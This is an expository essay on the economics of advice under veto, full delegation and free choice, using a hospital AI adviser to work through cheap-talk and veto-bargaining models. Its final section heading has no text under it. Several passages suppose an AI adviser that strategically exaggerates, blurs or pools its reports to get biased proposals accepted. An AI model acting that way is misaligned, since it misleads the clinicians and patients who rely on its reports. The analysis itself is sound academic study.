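# How honest and informative AI advice can be when humans hold a veto

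## Advice, veto power and what makes a report informative

Decision makers often depend on advisers who know the case better than they do, as patients depend on doctors, legislatures on their committees, and boards on their executives. Economists have studied such arrangements for more than four decades, and AI systems now act as the adviser in many of them. Whether the adviser reports what it believes, and how much the listener can learn from the report, depend on how far their aims differ and on what the listener is allowed to do after hearing the advice.

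Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that reads a patient's laboratory results and monitor traces and proposes how intensively to treat a suspected infection. The AI system is the adviser, and the clinician, who may refuse the proposal, is the decision-maker. If the clinician refuses, the patient stays on the current treatment, which is the default. The state is how ill the patient is, which only the adviser knows well. Suppose also that the developers trained the system to treat a missed infection as far worse than a needless course of antibiotics. For any given patient, its training then favours reports that lead to somewhat stronger treatment than a fully informed clinician would choose. The difference between those two treatments is the bias, and an adviser can have it and still estimate the illness perfectly.

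### Three ways to divide authority

The hospital could give the clinician more or less power than a veto does. Under full delegation, the system would set the treatment and nobody could refuse it. Under a veto, she can only accept the proposal or fall back on the default. Under free choice after advice, she hears the assessment and then prescribes whatever she likes.

Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, model full delegation, a veto and free choice as one game with three different endings. An agent privately sees a signal about which of two projects will succeed, and both the agent and the principal learn what a project would cost. Under full delegation, the agent then picks a project or none. Under a veto, the agent recommends a project, and the principal can only carry it out or drop it. Under free choice, the principal also hears a recommendation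 but may carry out the other project instead. The US Congress has similar rules for committee bills. A closed rule forbids amendments and so works as a veto, an open rule leaves the full chamber free to choose, and modified rules lie in between.

Each arrangement costs the decision-maker something different. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, compare them for an adviser who leans towards higher actions:

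| Arrangement | What the decision-maker may do | Action higher than she would like? | Information lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Veto | Accept, or take the default | Yes | Yes |
| Free choice after advice | Anything | No, on average | Yes |

An adviser with full control has no reason to hide anything, so its action reflects all it knows, shifted by its bias. A decision-maker who can choose freely corrects for the bias but gets a vaguer report. Under a veto, the decision suffers from both bias and lost information, because an adviser who fears refusal has a reason to distort its report to get its proposal accepted. Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply this to a doctor who earns more by treating more and a patient who may refuse treatment but cannot prescribe his own. The patient loses from both overtreatment and misdiagnosis. In their model the loss from misdiagnosis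 can be the larger of the two, and a study that counted only the volume of treatment would miss it.

Few AI products fit one row of the table exactly. A coding agent that asks before running a command resembles the veto case if the user can only approve or refuse. Many such tools also let the user edit the command, type a correction or ask for another attempt, and when these steps take little effort, the user is close to having free choice. Even then, a user who keeps asking for new proposals sees only what the system generates, so the choice is not entirely free. Running the same agent without confirmation is full delegation, as is using a spam filter whose discards nobody checks. Clinical decision support usually leaves the prescription to the clinician, so the hospital's pure veto is a simplification.

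Much everyday use of language models is formally free choice, because the user may do anything with the answer. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks in which the model has seen something the user has not, including summarising a résumé, ranking search results, explaining a legal clause and recommending an action from a private database record. But a recruiter who reads two hundred summaries in an afternoon has little practical choice beyond inviting the candidate or moving on, which is a default. Whether a tool belongs under veto or free choice therefore depends on the reader's time and access to the underlying facts, as well as on the options the interface offers.

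### Why a biased adviser blurs its report

When people can choose freely after receiving advice, the theory starts from cheap talk. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as communication that is costless, can take any form and need not be accurate. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), and economists usually call it the Crawford–Sobel model.

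The state is a number ω, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the hospital, 0 is a patient who needs no treatment and 1 is the sickest patient the ward sees. The adviser observes ω and sends a message. The clinician reads it and chooses a treatment intensity *a* on the same scale. Her loss is $(a-\omega)^2$, so she wants *a* to equal ω, and an error of 0.2 gives her four times the loss of an error of 0.1. The adviser's loss is $(a-\omega-b)^2$, where the bias *b* is how much higher it wants the treatment to be than she does. Both know *b*, the distribution of ω and each other's losses. With squared losses, the clinician's best response to any message is the average of the states in which the adviser sends it.

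Suppose b = 0.05, the adviser reports the exact state, and the clinician believes each report. For a patient at 0.40 the adviser favours 0.45, so it gains by reporting 0.45 instead. Once the clinician realises this, she subtracts 0.05 from every report. The adviser then gains by reporting 0.50, and the clinician does better to subtract 0.10. Whatever amount she subtracts, the adviser gains by inflating its report by 0.05 more than that, so exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone).

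Coarse messages stop the adviser from exaggerating by making even the smallest available exaggeration a large one. If the adviser can say only "mild", "moderate" or "severe", then calling a moderate case severe changes the treatment a lot, often by more than the adviser would like. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser divides the range of states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the patient falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

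The position of the boundaries follows from one condition. A patient exactly on the line between two intervals must leave the adviser indifferent between the two messages, or the adviser would redraw the line. Call the boundary *t* and the lengths of the intervals below and above it $\ell_j$ and $\ell_{j+1}$. The clinician treats each interval at its midpoint, so the two possible actions are $t-\ell_j/2$ and $t+\ell_{j+1}/2$. The adviser's favoured action, $t+b$, must lie halfway between them:

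$$t+b = t+\frac{\ell_{j+1}-\ell_j}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_{j+1}=\ell_j+4b.$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. The lengths must also add up to 1, which fixes the first of N intervals at $\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$. That length has to be positive, so N can grow only while N(N−1) is below 1/(2b). The largest number of intervals is

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil,$$

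where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number".

For b = 0.05 the expression inside the brackets is about 2.70, which gives three intervals. (With four, the first would need a length of −0.05.) The intervals are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 long, with boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the clinician responds to the three messages with treatments of about 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. The indifference condition holds at the second boundary because, for a patient at 0.467, the adviser favours 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733.

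Within an interval of length ℓ, the clinician's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and a patient falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals, about 0.0159. Without advice, she would treat everyone at 0.5, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.0833. The adviser's report removes about four-fifths of her loss, even though she cannot trust any precise number from it.

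The top interval accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the remaining loss, and the sickest patient gets the same treatment, 0.733, as one slightly less than half as ill. An adviser with an upward bias always has something to gain from claiming severe illness, so the claim carries little information. Reporting mild illness goes against the adviser's interest, so the clinician can take such a report almost at face value.

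For b = 0.05, an equilibrium can have at most three intervals, but it can also have fewer. One has two intervals and a loss of 0.0233. In another, known as babbling, the adviser's messages are unrelated to the state and the clinician ignores them. Babichenko and colleagues note that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that before the adviser sees the state both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, but this does not guarantee that they will reach it. If a clinician has learned to ignore an alert, the adviser has no reason to make it informative.

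The blurring hurts the adviser too. Its expected loss is the clinician's plus b², or about 0.0184. If it could commit to reporting ω exactly, and the clinician believed it, its loss would be only b², or 0.0025. The adviser bears the extra loss because it cannot make that commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap-talk theory suits language models because a model gives its advice after it has seen the case and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. The argument is reasonable, but a deployed model's behavior stays fixed between updates, so a developer who tested it, published the results and froze the model would provide something like the missing commitment. How well cheap-talk theory fits an AI adviser depends a good deal on whether anyone does this.

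A clinician who knows that the bias is small can do better by giving up control. Under full delegation the adviser sets every treatment at ω + 0.05 and she loses 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses when she hears the advice and chooses for herself. In this uniform model, delegation beats advice for every bias small enough for advice to convey anything (below 0.25), and it beats uninformed choice until the bias reaches about 0.29. Dessein (2002) showed more generally that a principal prefers to hand control to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. The effect of adding a veto depends heavily on the default.

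These results rely on simplifying assumptions. The most important for AI is that the clinician knows *b*, which a hospital that has just bought a system does not. Bias may also have more than one dimension. In Chiba and Leong's game, the agent can disagree with the principal about which project is better and, separately, about whether any project is worth its cost. These disagreements can offset each other, so the principal's gain from delegating does not shrink steadily as the bias over projects grows. The simple arithmetic also holds only in the uniform case. Babichenko and colleagues proved that for cheap-talk games in general, it is NP-hard (computationally intractable, as far as anyone knows) to decide whether any equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than babbling does.

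### A false report can be fully informative

Suppose the hospital's adviser follows a simpler habit and always reports the true state plus 0.05, so a patient at 0.40 is reported as 0.45 and a patient at 0.70 as 0.75. The adviser is never honest, but its reports are perfectly informative, because a clinician who knows the habit can subtract 0.05 and learn the exact state. The habit is not an equilibrium, for the reason already given, but an adviser whose training has not taught it to respond to her corrections may keep to it anyway. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models placed in the Crawford–Sobel game mostly did so.

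The adviser that reports in intervals is honest, but the clinician learns much less from it than from the constant exaggerator. Its report that "this patient is somewhere between 0.467 and 1" is true, and the adviser believes it. An adviser that says "some degree of illness is possible" of every patient is also honest, and she learns nothing from it.

A report is honest if it matches what the adviser believes, and informative to the extent that a reader who understands the adviser's habits can infer the state from it. A locum unfamiliar with the constant exaggerator takes its numbers literally and overtreats every patient by 0.05. Her loss of 0.0025 is still far below the loss of 0.0159 in the interval equilibrium, so a naive reader of a mild and steady exaggerator can do better than a sophisticated reader of a strategic one. She does worse if the hospital runs two systems, one exact and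 one that exaggerates a great deal, and she cannot tell which wrote the report.

The idea of honesty is hard to apply to AI advice for two reasons. First, under a veto the adviser's message is often a bare proposal, such as "treat at 0.45", which is neither true nor false. Only the assessment that comes with it, or what the clinician may fairly assume a recommendation means, can be judged for honesty. Second, an AI system's belief is hard to observe. Experimenters often tell the system the state and compare its report with what they told it, which works in a laboratory game but much less well for a model that has formed its own estimate from a scan. Such a model may also report its estimate honestly and still be wrong.

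### Two measures of informativeness

Leftover variance is the average squared error that remains when the reader uses the report as well as possible. In the example, it is the clinician's expected loss, which is 0 when the report reveals the state, 0.0833 when it reveals nothing, and 0.0159 in the three-interval equilibrium.

Mutual information measures how much a report reduces uncertainty about the state, regardless of how the reader uses the report. It is usually expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The adviser in the example sends the three messages with probabilities of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so a message carries about 1.4 bits on average. To get a score between 0 and 1, Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 equal bins and divide the information in the message by the 4.3 bits needed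 to identify the bin. The values below are theirs, except the row for b = 0.05 and the percentages, which were calculated with the same formulas.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Leftover variance | As a share of the no-advice value | Mutual information (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 4% | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 16% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 19% | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 32% | 0.22 |
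| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 42% | 0.18 |

Both measures worsen as the bias grows. At b = 0.05 the report removes 81 per cent of the clinician's squared error, but its mutual information score is only 0.30. Small mistakes add little to squared error, so a rough sorting into three groups already removes most of it. Mutual information reaches its maximum only when the report identifies the exact bin. The same adviser can therefore look quite useful in a study that uses squared error and evasive in one that uses mutual information.

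Neither number is enough to tell whether the decision-maker is well served. Under full delegation, the adviser's choice reveals the state completely, so the leftover variance is zero, but the clinician still loses b² on every patient because she cannot act on what she has learned. She can be in a similar position when she holds a veto. She may interpret the proposal correctly, know that it is a little too strong, and still accept it because the default is worse.

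## Theory of proposals that can only be accepted or rejected

Proposals can tell a clinician more when she can only accept or reject them, because she cannot act freely on what she learns. Suppose the default is a treatment of 0.40 and the adviser's bias is 0.05, as before. The adviser proposes 0.70. She knows that it proposes 0.05 more than the patient needs, so she infers that the right treatment is 0.65. But she has to choose between 0.70, which is 0.05 too strong, and 0.40, which is 0.25 too weak, so she accepts. The adviser gets the treatment it favours and has no reason to propose anything else. If she could choose freely, she would cut the treatment to 0.65, the adviser would gain by asking for more, and the two would end up with the three vague messages of the cheap-talk equilibrium.

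Li and Li (2013) found a similar effect in a model where the decision-maker can commit only to limiting the set of decisions she will choose from after hearing the adviser's report. In the best equilibrium for her, every decision in that set leans towards the adviser's preference, and after hearing the report she would like to correct it. Because she can't, the adviser reports more precisely, and she may end up better off than if she had delegated the decision entirely. A veto is a cruder limit of the same kind because it leaves her only two options, one of them chosen by the adviser.

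### Where the default blurs the proposals

The argument breaks down for patients whom the default suits fairly well. Take a patient at 0.42. If the adviser proposed 0.47, the treatment it favours, and the clinician inferred the state from that, she would see that the default misses by 0.02 and the proposal by 0.05. She would refuse. With squared losses, she accepts a proposal *p* above the default *d* only if the average state behind that proposal lies at least halfway between the two:

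$$E[\omega \mid p] \;\ge\; \frac{p+d}{2}.$$

If every proposal revealed the state exactly, *p* would equal ω + b and the condition would reduce to ω ≥ d + b, where d + b is 0.45 here. Exact proposals therefore cannot work for patients whose ω is slightly below 0.45.

The adviser's incentives extend the blur past 0.45, so exact proposals do not resume there. Suppose she accepted 0.50 and everything above it. For a patient at 0.42, the adviser favours 0.47, which is closer to 0.50 than to the default, so it would propose 0.50. It would do the same for every patient between 0.40 and 0.45. The patients behind a proposal of 0.50 would then average 0.425, below the 0.45 she requires, and she would refuse it. She can accept 0.50 only if sicker patients share that proposal and raise the average.

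Lubensky and Schmidbauer worked out how far the blur has to reach. They describe any equilibrium of the veto game as a division of the states into separating intervals, where each state gets its own proposal, and pooling intervals, where a whole range of states gets the same one. For a middling default, which at b = 0.05 means anything from 0.05 to 0.85, they proved that no equilibrium has a separating interval anywhere between d − b and d + 3b. They then found the most informative equilibrium. With the default at 0.40 it looks like this:

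| True state | Treatment proposed | Average state behind the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | State + 0.05 | The exact state |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.40 (the default) | 0.375 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| Above 0.55 | State + 0.05 | The exact state |

The adviser must have nothing to gain by moving a patient across any of the four breaks. At 0.35 it favours 0.40, which is the proposal on both sides of the break. At 0.40 it favours 0.45, halfway between the proposals on either side, 0.40 and 0.50. At 0.50 it favours 0.55, halfway between 0.50 and 0.60. At 0.55 it favours 0.60, which is again the proposal on both sides.

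The clinician must also be willing to accept. When the adviser proposes 0.50, the average patient is at 0.45, halfway between the proposal and the default, so she is just willing. When it proposes 0.60, she needs an average of at least 0.50, and the average is 0.525. Proposals above 0.60 miss by 0.05, while the default would miss by more than 0.15. For the mildest patients, the proposal is below the default, and the default would overshoot by more than the proposal does. If the adviser made an unexpected proposal, such as 0.45, she would infer that the patient is at 0.40 and refuse. The adviser would then get the default, which it could have proposed anyway.

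On these terms she never refuses any of the adviser's proposals, but the threat of refusal determines every proposal made for patients between 0.35 and 0.55. A hospital that looked only at the log would see no refusals and might wrongly conclude that the veto has no effect.

Her expected loss is

$$b^2+\tfrac43 b^3 = 0.0025+0.00017 \approx 0.00267,$$

about a sixth of the 0.0159 she loses when she chooses freely after advice. The b² comes from accepting treatments that are on average 0.05 too strong. The other term is the variance of the gap between treatment and state, which Lubensky and Schmidbauer use to measure informativeness (the smaller it is, the more informative the equilibrium). By the leftover-variance measure the difference is starker. If an outsider read the proposals and could prescribe freely without the adviser reacting, his expected loss would be about 0.0001, roughly a hundred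 and fiftieth of the free-choice figure.

The adviser gains even more, since its loss falls from 0.0184 to 0.00017. Even so, treatments within the blurred range often differ from what it prefers. A patient at 0.41 receives 0.50, which is stronger than either the adviser's preferred 0.46 or the clinician's 0.41. A patient at 0.49 also receives 0.50, but the adviser prefers 0.54. If the system attaches an assessment to each proposal and chooses it to match the proposed number, it will overstate the illness of some patients in this range and understate that of others.

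The blurred range is always 4b wide and moves with the default, and the clinician's loss stays at 0.00267 for any default between 0.05 and 0.85. Whoever sets the default therefore also decides which patients get the least precise proposals, namely those for whom the default is a serious alternative. A default above 0.85 leaves no room above it for exact proposals. If the default is 0.95 or higher, the clinician will accept nothing stronger, so all of the sickest patients get the default.

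### Committees, closed rules and the choice of equilibrium

Political scientists came to this game by asking why the US Congress would give up the right to amend its committees' bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel offered an informational answer in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). A committee has to spend effort to learn what a policy will do. It has more reason to do so if the full chamber cannot amend its bill, and both sides can end up with a better policy.

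In the hospital example, suppose the adviser could skip the analysis and the clinician would know that it had. Under free choice, the clinician would treat everyone at 0.50 without the analysis, and learning the state would cut the adviser's expected loss by about 0.067. Under a veto, the uninformed adviser could get 0.55 accepted, and learning the state would cut its expected loss by about 0.083. The veto therefore raises the adviser's gain from doing the analysis by nearly a quarter.

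The equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel studied has two pooled proposals around the default instead of three. In its tightest version, with our numbers, the adviser proposes 0.40 for patients between 0.35 and 0.45 and 0.60 for those between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.45 the adviser favours 0.50, halfway between the two proposals. The clinician is just willing to accept 0.60 because the patients who get it average 0.50. Her loss is 0.00317, somewhat higher than 0.00267 but still a fifth of the loss under free choice.

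Krishna and Morgan reworked the theory in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) and found the version with three pooled proposals. They concluded that when all the members of a committee lean the same way, no rule extracts all their information, but the closed rule extracts more than the open one, and this gain outweighs what the chamber loses by accepting biased bills. When the members lean in different directions, the open rule can be fully efficient and the closed rule never is. By that reasoning, a hospital that runs two AI systems with opposite biases has a reason to let the clinician hear both and choose freely.

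Lubensky and Schmidbauer later proved that no equilibrium of the veto game is more informative than Krishna and Morgan's, but the players may not settle on it. When the clinician chooses the treatment freely, her best response to each message is unique, so the first boundary between messages fixes all the others. When she can only accept or reject a proposal, she will accept any that beats the default on average, so at almost every step the next boundary could go in a continuum of places.

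Some of these equilibria are very bad. Suppose the clinician reads every proposal other than 0.40 as a sign that the patient is at 0.40, and so refuses it. The adviser then can do no better than to propose 0.40 for everyone, so she never sees evidence that would lead her to revise her reading. Her expected loss is 0.0933. Treating everyone at 0.50 would reduce it to 0.0833, but the veto doesn't allow her to do that. Lubensky and Schmidbauer defend their choice of the most informative equilibrium partly by arguing that the beliefs behind it are reasonable. Those beliefs satisfy, for example, the intuitive criterion, a standard test that rules out attributing an unexpected move to someone who could not gain from it. But passing a test of beliefs doesn't establish what a particular clinician and a particular system will do when they have no shared history.

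There is little laboratory evidence from human players, and it is mixed. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018) had two committee members advise a legislature under either an open or a closed rule. The advisers improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases, and more extreme biases made their advice less useful, as the theory predicts. Lubensky and Schmidbauer interpreted an earlier version of the experiment as some support for Gilligan and Krehbiel's simpler equilibrium over the more informative one. This evidence applies only indirectly to the hospital, because a legislature with two advisers can check one against the other.

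People also seem to do better under free choice than the theory predicts, which narrows the veto's advantage. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran an experiment in which a worker knew which of four states applied and a manager did not. In three states both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could listen to the worker and then decide, or hand over the decision, with or without excluding some projects. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly in the conflict state, so their advice was more informative than in the pure-strategy equilibria, where nobody randomises. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof favour the explanation that a modest share of managers take messages at face value, which gives even calculating workers a reason to keep their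 messages meaningful. Managers often kept the decision for themselves, and those who delegated excluded more projects when interests were less aligned. The experiment had no veto treatment, so it can't show whether credulous managers would improve proposals in the same way.

### Veto against full delegation

If a veto improves on free choice by stopping the clinician from correcting the adviser, she might do even better by giving up the veto too. Dessein argued in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that keeping a veto typically makes the principal (here, the clinician) worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004) restates the result for the uniform model, where full delegation beats a veto whenever the bias is at most (1 − d)/3 and d is the default. With a default of 0.40, that limit is 0.20.

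The clinician's losses at b = 0.05 show why. For four patients in five, the veto changes nothing because she accepts the treatment the adviser would have imposed. For the remaining fifth, whose states lie in the blurred range, her average loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.0033. The table gives expected losses for each arrangement, calculated from these models' formulas.

| Arrangement, with b = 0.05 | Clinician's loss | Adviser's loss |
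|---|---|---|
| Free choice, three messages | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Veto, default 0.40, she refuses everything | 0.0933 | 0.1058 |
| Veto, default 0.40, two pooled proposals | 0.00317 | 0.00067 |
| Veto, default 0.40, three pooled proposals | 0.00267 | 0.00017 |
| Full delegation | 0.00250 | 0 |
| Veto, default 0.95 | 0.00233 | 0.00033 |

The gap between delegation and the most informative equilibrium under a veto is about 7 per cent, which is small compared with the gap between either of them and free choice. It can also vanish. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point out that the most informative equilibrium is not the best one for the clinician. If she also refuses anything above 0.95, the adviser proposes 0.95 for all patients sicker than 0.90, which loses some information but reduces the worst overtreatment. Her loss is then exactly 0.0025, the same as under delegation. But this equilibrium requires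 her to respond to a proposal of 1.00 by falling back on 0.40, which makes sense only if she believes the proposal was meant for a much less sick patient, and it is hard to see why she would.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion to Dessein's. In his model, a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are likely enough. Some economists attribute the disagreement to the default, which favours the veto in Marino's model but not in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute it to how often each kind of case occurs.

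The hospital example illustrates their argument. Under delegation, patients who need a treatment between 0.35 and 0.40 get one that is 0.05 too strong. Under the veto they get 0.40, and her average loss on them is a third as large. Only 5 per cent of patients fall in this band when all states are equally likely. If the band becomes more common while the relative frequencies of all other patients stay the same, nobody's strategy has to change, because the adviser's incentives don't depend on how common a state is and the average patient behind each pooled proposal stays the same. Once the band holds about 14 per cent of patients, the veto is better than delegation. A hospital where the current treatment is already about right for many patients could easily be in that position, so the ranking of veto and delegation depends on the mix of cases at least as much as on the adviser's bias.

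Mylovanov let the decision-maker choose the default. With the right default, a veto serves her at least as well as any other deterministic arrangement without payments between the two sides in this model. In the hospital example, the right default is 1 − b, or 0.95. The adviser then proposes ω + 0.05 for every patient up to 0.90, and 0.95 for anyone sicker. The decision-maker accepts the proposals below 0.95 because, although they are slightly too strong, the default is even stronger. For the sickest tenth of patients, the treatment stays at 0.95, which is closer on average to what she wants than the adviser's own choice would be. Her loss is 0.00233, lower than under delegation.

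He also proved a more general result, the Veto-Power Principle. With a suitable default, a veto can reproduce the outcome of any mechanism without payments or lotteries, even one that requires the principal to bind herself completely, as long as the agent does not lean upwards in low states and downwards in high ones. A good default does not guarantee a good outcome, however, because the same default can lead to more than one equilibrium. If the default is 0.300, a veto can reproduce the free-choice equilibrium from the previous section, with the adviser proposing only 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733 and the clinician refusing everything else. In a better equilibrium with the same default, her loss is 0.00267.

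Mylovanov's best default would be odd in a hospital because it is close to the strongest treatment that anyone would ever want, and it becomes more extreme as the adviser's bias shrinks. It works because she nearly always prefers the proposal to the default. She must also have no milder fallback. Mylovanov shows that if she could replace a refused proposal with, say, 0.90, she would overrule proposals slightly above 0.90 to correct for the bias, and the arrangement would no longer work. The result assumes that she knows the bias exactly and that the adviser makes no mistakes. If a faulty system proposed something absurd for a mild case, her only alternative would be nearly the maximum treatment. A hospital that wants the veto as protection against malfunction will want a safe default, but in this model she loses some information with a safe default.

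A different kind of commitment helps when the adviser is so biased that it wants the same outcome in every state. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, give the example of a policy-maker whose options are a mild policy, an aggressive policy and the status quo. Each new policy suits one of two equally likely states. She gains 1 from a suitable policy, loses 3 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 from the status quo. In either state, her adviser values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and the status quo at 0. If she believed and accepted every proposal, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, and she would lose 1 on average.

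Suppose instead that she commits in advance to always approve the mild policy and to approve the aggressive one at random half the time. The adviser now expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If it tells the truth, she gains 3/4 on average. The commitment is essential, because once she believes that an aggressive proposal is truthful, she would rather approve it every time. Without the commitment, there is still an equilibrium in which the adviser proposes the aggressive policy in a third of the cases that call for the mild one and she approves aggressive proposals half the time, but her average gain drops to 1/3. Hu and Lei show that in their setting, which excludes payments, no mechanism that leaves the adviser willing to tell the truth does better for her than random vetoes of this kind. The truthful outcome depends on the adviser choosing honesty when it is exactly indifferent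 between lying and telling the truth.

### A doctor who profits from treatment

In Lubensky and Schmidbauer's model, a doctor earns a margin *m* on each unit of treatment and the patient pays *c* per unit. For an illness of severity ω, the doctor therefore prefers a treatment of ω + *m* and the patient prefers ω − *c*. The default is no treatment. When *m* and *c* are both 0.05, the doctor in the most informative equilibrium prescribes nothing for illnesses below 0.05, a treatment of 0.20 for those between 0.05 and 0.25, and 0.40 for those between 0.25 and 0.35. Above 0.35, the doctor prescribes ω + 0.05.

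Patients at 0.10 and 0.20 therefore both get 0.20, which is more than the doctor would want for the first, even given the financial interest, and less than the doctor would want for the second. The doctor can't propose anything in between, because patients would suspect a milder illness and refuse. Models in which the patient obeys predict only overtreatment, and the patient would lose 0.0050 in such a model. With the right to refuse, the patient loses about 0.0058, of which roughly 0.0051 comes from the average level of treatment and 0.0006 from the vagueness of the diagnosis. So this patient would be better off without the veto, as in Dessein's result.

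In the 2016 working paper's formula, the loss from misdiagnosis (the information loss) is at most about a third of the loss from overtreatment for the range of biases the paper covers (*m* and *c* adding up to at most a quarter), and about an eighth in the example. The formula therefore does not support the paper's claim that the loss from misdiagnosis may exceed the loss from overtreatment. The abstract of the published version, *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2018), says only that the information loss "can be substantial".

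More surprisingly, insurance improves the doctor's advice in Lubensky and Schmidbauer's model. Suppose an insurer covers part of the price and charges a fair premium, so that *c* falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The average amount of treatment stays the same, because in this equilibrium it depends only on the doctor's margin. The patient becomes less inclined to refuse, so the doctor has less reason to distort the diagnosis, and the information loss falls by about two-thirds. Both the patient and the doctor are better off. Raising the doctor's margin instead makes the patient worse off, with more treatment and worse information. The model fits studies they cite in which patients' out-of-pocket costs had only a modest effect on how much care they received, but plenty of other models would predict the same.

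### When the only answers are yes and no

Many decisions, such as whether a bank approves a loan, are yes or no, so an adviser cannot exaggerate by degree. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models such a decision about a project that is either good or bad, where the agent gains more from a good project than the principal does.

Suppose a treatment helps 40 per cent of patients and harms the rest, and the clinician counts help as +1, harm as −1 and no treatment as 0. The adviser differs only in counting help as +2. It sees a score s between 0 and 1 for each patient, with density 2s among patients the treatment would help and 2(1 − s) among the others, so high scores are more common among those it would help. If the clinician could see the score, she would treat patients above 0.60. The adviser says "accept" for everyone above about 0.43. Its "accept" therefore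 covers both patients between 0.43 and 0.60, whom she would rather leave untreated, and patients above 0.60, whom she would treat.

She follows the advice because treatment would help about 62 per cent of the patients the adviser marks "accept", so she gains on average by agreeing. But the adviser recommends treatment for 33 per cent of the patients whom treatment would harm, compared with 16 per cent for an unbiased adviser, and her average gain per patient falls from 0.160 to 0.131. She keeps following the advice until the adviser values help six times as much as she does. Beyond that point, too few of the patients marked "accept" would benefit, and she rejects treatment for everyone.

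Garfagnini and colleagues show that when there are only two possible actions and the adviser's bias is small enough for advice to matter, free choice and full delegation lead to the same decisions, and a veto does too, since the clinician would choose not to treat if she had no advice. When the bias is large, the veto protects her from an adviser who would treat nearly everyone. She therefore loses nothing by keeping the veto, whereas on a continuous scale with a middling default she loses a little information.

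That changes if she has evidence of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues find that a unanimity rule, under which a project goes ahead only if both principal and agent vote for it, does worse than having the agent give advice that the principal weighs against her own signal. Under unanimity, the agent knows that its vote matters only when the principal also votes yes, which is a sign that the project is good, so it votes yes on weaker evidence. An adviser that responds to incentives in this way would set a lower bar just because a competent human checks its work. Garfagnini and colleagues also find that a principal may get a more demanding adviser if she can commit to ignoring some of her own information.

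### When the adviser cannot predict a refusal

In the hospital's veto game with a default of 0.40, the adviser knew exactly which proposals the clinician would accept, so it had no reason to make one she would refuse. In practice she often knows things it does not, such as what the patient wants. Suppose the default is still 0.40, the adviser favours 0.65, and it believes the clinician's preferred treatment is equally likely to be anything from 0.40 to 0.70. If it proposes 0.65, she accepts 58 per cent of the time. Its best single proposal is about 0.58, which she accepts 70 per cent of the time. She now sometimes refuses even though both sides behave sensibly, and the proposal understates what the adviser wants.

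A human with a veto could tell the adviser in advance what she will accept, but she has a reason to overstate her reluctance. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) analyses this problem with a president who speaks to Congress before it drafts a bill. Talk still helps, but in equilibrium it can lead to at most two different bills. Congress passes its favourite version if the president sounds accommodating and a compromise if he threatens a veto, and he may still veto the compromise.

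*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) lets the proposer offer a menu instead of a single bill. Under fairly broad conditions, the proposer's best menu contains every option between the status quo and the proposer's own favourite. In the example, the adviser would offer any treatment from 0.40 to 0.65. The clinician would take the one she prefers in five cases out of six and 0.65 in the rest, and the adviser's expected loss would fall from 0.022 to 0.017. An adviser that is unsure what the clinician wants can therefore serve its own interests by giving up most of its control over the proposal, because a menu eliminates refusals, the outcome it likes least.

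In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden let the proposer supply evidence along with the proposal. They assume that it commits to a test of the facts and to publishing the result, which is a much stronger assumption than cheap talk. If the veto player has squared losses, the proposer does best either by revealing nothing or by running a test with only two possible results. It reveals something when it expects enough disagreement, and otherwise makes its proposal without evidence.

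## Theory of an AI adviser whose aims may differ from the user's

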